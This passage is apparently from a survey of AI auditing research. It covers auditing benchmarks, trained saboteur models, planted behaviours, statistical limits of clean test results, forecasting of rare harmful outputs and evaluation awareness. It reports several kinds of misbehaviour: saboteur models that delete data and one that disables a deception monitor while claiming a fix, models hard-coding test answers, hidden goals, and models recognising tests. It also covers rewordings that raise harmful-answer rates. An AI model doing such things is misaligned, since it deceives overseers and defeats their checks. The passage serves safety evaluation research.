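The researchers also tested the tools without an auditor, by asking a judge model whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't raise the auditor's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

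One cause is that auditors don't use the tool enough, as with text completion. Another is that the tool distracts them. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped auditors find models that defer to users even when the users are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries). But with them, auditors found the behaviour related to animal welfare less often (37 of 64 runs, compared with 60).

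Steering models towards honesty distracted the auditor in a different way. The steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the auditor wasted time on them.

The auditor can also see the evidence and misinterpret it. One model becomes steadily more excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but auditors took it for flattery. Another model cheats at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features about the format of such problems, and the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

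Better auditors could make these failures less common, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available. For now, showing in an experiment that a tool produces useful evidence doesn't show that an audit using it will find more.

### Three saboteurs that didn't hide

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models.

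Anthropic uses Claude to write research code and help test later models, so sabotage by one model could make the next one less safe. Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or giving unhelpful answers, though the models mostly behaved normally on other work. The researchers then put five models, including these three, through a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model.

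Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from roughly 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to read the results. He correctly identified which three of the five models were saboteurs. He put the chance that each of these was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and the chance for each of the other two below 50%.

Some of the evidence was blatant. In one conversation, the model had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI output for signs of deception. The model removed the patterns the program searched for, so that it would no longer detect anything, and reported that the problem was fixed.

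The agent would have missed two of the three saboteurs without the researcher. It scored individual conversations correctly almost every time, but neither its summary nor its average scores distinguished those two from the harmless models. In a hypothetical set of 2,100 conversations, if ten scored 10 for sabotage and the rest scored 2, the average would be only 2.04. The researcher identified those two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

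This is encouraging, but the models were easy to catch in the most important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to conceal anything. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The models' sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to the company, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. In one respect the test was harder than a real audit, because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

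A model that sabotaged work only through plausible mistakes would be much harder to catch. No single conversation would prove sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what it ought to achieve, which the researchers haven't seen their agents do effectively. The test also doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

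The sample was also small. An auditor who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 29%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. AuditBench is better evidence about concealment, and its results were much worse, though its auditor was a small model working without human help.

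### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The main objection to all of these tests is that a planted behaviour may not resemble one that arises in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model intensively on one thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours and found that this training leaves signs in their internal activity, which an auditor can read by comparing each model with the original. A behaviour that arises in ordinary training might leave no such signs if it develops gradually, alongside thousands of others.

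Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same harmless behaviours in different ways: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. For the most realistic version, they altered part of Olmo 2's original preference training data and repeated that stage of training. This approximates a model whose ordinary training data happened to contain the behaviour.

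A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each model showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of inspecting the models' internals, which worked much better on some versions than on others. The realistic version was often among the hardest to inspect, and models that had learned the behaviour from the answers of another model in which it was planted were usually harder still. This suggests that published results overstate how well inspection would work on natural behaviours, although all the models tested were small, with about a billion parameters.

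### Or too hard?

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compare two models that show the false beliefs about cakes equally often. One chats normally, while the other repeats itself when asked ordinary questions. They inspected both models with the logit lens, which converts a model's activity partway through its calculation into the words it would predict at that point. Words related to cakes appeared more often in the undamaged model.

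A similar pattern appeared across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens tended to reveal planted behaviours better in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

Damage can also make ordinary questioning fail. Another set of models had learned in training to apply a hidden rule to decisions such as whether to buy a car, and to answer only "yes" or "no". In the example that Wang and colleagues show, the model gives no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would fail here because of how researchers built the model, not because the model hid its rule well.

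A planted behaviour may also differ in kind from the behaviour an audit is meant to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes. A model trained to give false answers may have learned only a reflex. A method that detects the reflex might miss a model that works out when a lie would be useful, and vice versa.

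An auditor may also fail to find a behaviour because it was planted too weakly and the model rarely shows it. Kane and colleagues guarded against this by using only AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviours.

### Making better test models

One reply to the objection is to plant each behaviour in several ways, as AuditBench does, and trust only the methods that work however the behaviour was planted. This is sensible, but all of AuditBench's models had narrow training on top of a finished model, so a weakness they share could skew every comparison.

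Researchers can also check their models for damage before using them. Wang and colleagues report that AuditBench and the original auditing game measured only how often the behaviour appeared, although the AuditBench paper does mention checks for unintended behaviours and for worse instruction-following. They recommend preference training over imitation, and advise against automatically mixing in ordinary chat data, which made some models worse. They also suggest blending the planted model with the original:

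W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

Here W stands for the model's weights, and q is a number between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the model has the full behaviour and all the damage, and at q = 0 it is the original model. A researcher looks for a value in between that removes most of the damage while the behaviour still appears reliably.

Researchers can instead test audits on faults that nobody planted. Anthropic's conversational agent found some in Claude 4 before its release, including a tendency for conversations to drift into a state the company called "spiritual bliss". Such findings show that the agents can detect more than planted faults, but nobody knows what share of Claude 4's faults the agent found.

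## How much can a search that finds nothing rule out?

If a developer runs 10,000 tests on a model and it passes them all, it could still fail 300,000 times in a billion conversations. Even that figure assumes the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Researchers can estimate some of the remaining risk from near misses. But running more tests of the same kind won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if users put it in situations unlike any the testers tried.

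### The rule of three

Suppose a behaviour appears in each conversation with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n conversations in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean conversations can work out how large p would have to be for that result to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

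p ≈ 3/n

When n tests find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 such tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 in a billion.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a search of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. A developer would need three billion tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is at most one failure per billion conversations.

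### When the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. Auditors often miss planted behaviours, and judge models make mistakes too. If a judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 600,000 in a billion.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 prompts with 100 answers each, and whether the model misbehaves depends entirely on the prompt. The extra answers then add nothing, and the limit is 3 in 100.

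The most serious problem is that testers rarely draw their prompts from real use. The invented assistant recommends one hotel chain only to travellers who mention a dog. If 1% of users mention a dog and no test prompt does, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with ten million biased recommendations in a billion conversations. A million more tests that don't mention a dog wouldn't reduce that number. Tests can also be harsher than real use. If they are, a clean result is more reassuring than the rule implies, but it's hard to say how much more.

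A developer with access to real traffic can avoid much of this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has the new model reply to a uniform sample of past conversations to predict how often known kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release. For kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this was more accurate than testing on deliberately challenging prompts in 4 out of 4 cases, and more accurate than relying on the rate before release in 8 out of 11. When the rate changed less, it was more accurate in only 2 out of 5 and 3 out of 9 cases, respectively. Differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools worked, caused more error than differences between old and new conversations.

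### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether the model failed doesn't show how close it came. In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measure this closeness using each query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to that query shows a particular behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. A small test of such queries would probably show no failures, even though some queries would be closer to failure than others.

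The researchers found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. To extrapolate, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

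ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back gives the forecast, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))), which is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, and on a straight line it falls to three quarters of its previous value with every further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, one in 100,000 about 2%, and one in a million about 5%. A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failures, but could still forecast that a large deployment would include queries that fail fairly often.

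### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked those forecasts against the results on larger samples. In most of the experiments, they saved computing time by measuring the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, rather than of any harmful answer.

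When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, including forecasts from as few as 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

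The risk can be high even if every elicitation probability is tiny. The probability of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The researchers always drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things. A forecast also has to be about a specific behaviour, since nobody can calculate an elicitation probability without knowing what counts as a failure.

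Later work found that the forecasts can be wrong even when the model's use doesn't change. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts from the same set.

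This can happen when the deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. If one prompt in 20,000 contains a trigger, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 95% chance of containing none, while a million prompts from users would contain about 50. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about those 50, no method of extrapolation will work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and typically by a factor of about 3 for a small model on the toxic prompts. The method addresses risks the developer already knows about.

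### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Measuring a very small elicitation probability by sampling takes a lot of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and sampling from the copy. They then correct for the steering:

estimate = average of h(x) × p_original(x) / p_steered(x)

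Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model classifies answer x as harmful and 0 otherwise, and the other terms are the two models' probabilities of giving that answer. If the steered copy gives harmful answers half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it needs access to the model's weights.

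The researchers also sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next word, and the share that got at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 sampled.

| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
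| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains results like these as an effect of alignment training, which pushes bad answers towards the edges of the model's distribution, where they are rare but still possible. But the last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo show that the judge wrongly flagged their harmless answers less often than that, though some of the successes could still be false alarms.

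### Why 1% for one prompt isn't 1% in use

An elicitation probability applies to one query. To get the rate in use, a tester has to weight each query by how often people send it:

rate in use = P(x₁) × p(x₁) + P(x₂) × p(x₂) + …

where P(x) is the share of conversations that contain query x and p(x) is its elicitation probability. Suppose one of the rarer behaviours in WeirdChat appears in 1% of answers to a kind of prompt that makes up one conversation in a million. It would then occur about ten times in a billion conversations. If the prompt made up one conversation in 100, it would occur 100,000 times.

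A tester also can't assume that similar prompts have similar rates of harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would have thought the model safe on this request. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but users also phrase the same question in many ways.

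*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of summarising a model's propensity in one score, partly because the score depends on which situations the benchmark contains. In an invented example, a model insults 10% of angry users and nobody else. A benchmark in which half the users are angry would give a rate of 5%, but if only 2% of real users are angry, the rate in use is 0.2%.

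### How many kinds of behaviour remain unseen?

The rule of three and the forecasts both apply to a behaviour that somebody has named. The Good-Turing method estimates how much behaviour of any kind a tester has yet to see. It is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and ecologists use it to study species that a survey has missed.

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples:

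chance that the next sample shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) / n

Suppose a developer reads 1,000 random conversations and sorts them by what the model did. Most show nothing unusual, a few odd behaviours turn up repeatedly, and 50 turn up once each. The chance that the next conversation shows a behaviour not yet seen is then about 50/1,000, or 5%.

We can use the behaviours already seen to estimate those that haven't appeared. Suppose a behaviour occurs in each conversation with probability p. The probability that it is absent from n conversations and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Its average contribution to the estimate is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same if p is small. This holds for every kind of behaviour, so the totals are also nearly equal.

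*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case squared error of the estimate is at most 0.6179/n for n samples. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is at most about 2.5 percentage points, so 5% is a reasonable rough figure. But this probability doesn't show how many kinds of behaviour remain unseen. A 5% chance could come from 50 behaviours that each occur in one conversation in 1,000, or from 50,000 that each occur in one in a million.

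Researchers have used the method on language models, mainly to study why the models state false facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) apply it to facts that appear only once in the training data. Neither paper counts kinds of behaviour, which would be harder because somebody has to decide which behaviours are of the same kind. If the developer above decided that ten of the 50 behaviours were all forms of flattery, only 40 would be left that appeared once, and the estimate would fall to 4%.

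The mathematics also requires independent samples from a fixed source, which a directed search doesn't provide. When a search finds a prompt that scores well, it tries many similar ones, so a behaviour that would have appeared once appears fifty times, and the estimate comes out too low. Other searches, such as the one in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, penalise prompts that resemble earlier ones, which could make the estimate too high. In both cases, the result would describe what the search is likely to find next, not what users will see. A developer would do better to apply the method to a random sample of real conversations, using judges like OpenAI's that group problems into themes without a preset list.

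### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are informative. If it recognises 90% of 10,000 clean tests, only about 1,000 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests don't limit that rate at all.

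In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to evaluate the model. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. OpenAI's scores, for example, rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

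These scores depend on the transcripts. Whichever model was judging, it tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and in one experiment, which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation. The conversations also came from public sources, which may differ from a company's actual traffic. A more basic limitation is that a model might distinguish tests from real use when asked but never do so otherwise.

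Evidence about what models do without being asked comes mostly from their developers, who publish a report on each model's testing, called a system card, when they release it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant awareness of tests, which the model did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity suggested awareness of a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The awareness showed only in the internal activity in 6.5% of turns, while the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, so reading the transcripts alone would have missed most of it.

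It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. The model may have been behaving better because it recognised tests. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" but considered the trend worth watching. Tests that find no misbehaviour in current models are probably still informative, though less so than their number suggests.

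### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Even unlimited observation of a model that never detected a test would leave some questions open. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for an idealised agent that uses an internal model of cause and effect to choose whatever it expects to work best. They assume the agent correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it, and ask whether an observer can rule out any of its decisions in a new environment.

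Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI is about to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. The table shows how often each treatment would succeed according to two possible internal models.

| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far, according to either model | 40% | 60% |
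| Blood pressure fixed, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The two internal models match all the observed data exactly, including the correlation between blood pressure and recovery. With either model, an AI would choose B for the patients observed so far, but with the second it would switch to A for the new patients. Watching another million patients from the original population couldn't reveal which model the AI has.

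An observer can sometimes do better. In this example, the smallest possible advantage of B over A in the new situation is

P_B(level, success) + P_A(level, failure) − 1

where P_B(level, success) is the share of observed patients on B who already had the relevant blood pressure and recovered, and P_A(level, failure) is the share on A who had it and didn't recover. The observed shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the result is −0.4, and the AI might prefer A. But suppose 95% of the observed patients already had that blood pressure, and B worked for 80% of them and A for 40%. The result would be 0.76 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.33, which rules out A. Prediction works when the new situation was already common in the old data.

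Bellot and colleagues prove that if the environment changes in a way nobody can specify, no amount of data on past behaviour rules out any decision. This is a worst-case result, because it allows for every internal model that fits the observations, and a real AI's may be much less strange. The proof also doesn't establish that language models use an internal model to choose actions. But its assumptions mostly make the observer's job easier. For example, when the researchers allowed the medical AI to be slightly wrong about its original environment, the lower limit fell from −0.4 to −0.55.

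### Varying the situation on purpose

Bellot and colleagues also show that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range of things it might do in a new one, which is a good reason to vary tests instead of repeating them. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied tests on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They built 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down, and varied 12 factors in each.

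Six of the factors would matter to an agent pursuing its own aims, including whether its goals conflicted with those of the humans, whether it faced replacement and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. The listed settings allow more than seven million combinations per workplace, far too many to try, so the researchers chose a random setting for each factor in every run. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted the equation

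log(odds of misbehaviour) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings, each c is the effect of one factor, and b depends on the model and the workplace.

Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with the humans' goals, and telling it to act independently or to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of. When a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. In a scenario about buying computer chips, the newest Claude models almost always sent an email the user had asked for unless there was a conflict of goals. A tester who left out the conflict would have found almost no misbehaviour. The misbehaviour may have been harmless, though, as the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email.

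The project also illustrates how little it can mean to find no misbehaviour. The researchers typically saw none in the first versions of the workplaces, and had to revise the scenarios until some appeared. To avoid designing the scenarios around the result they expected, they tried each revision on random settings and random models, not just on the combination they expected to work. Many pairs of model and workplace still produced no misbehaviour.

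Because of these revisions, the results are better evidence about what makes misbehaviour more likely than about how often it happens in use. Some models also mentioned that they might be in a test. The equation is limited too, because it adds up the effects of the factors separately. If a model misbehaved only when two particular settings occurred together, the equation would spread the effect across both factors. The random runs would probably include that combination, but someone would have to look for it.
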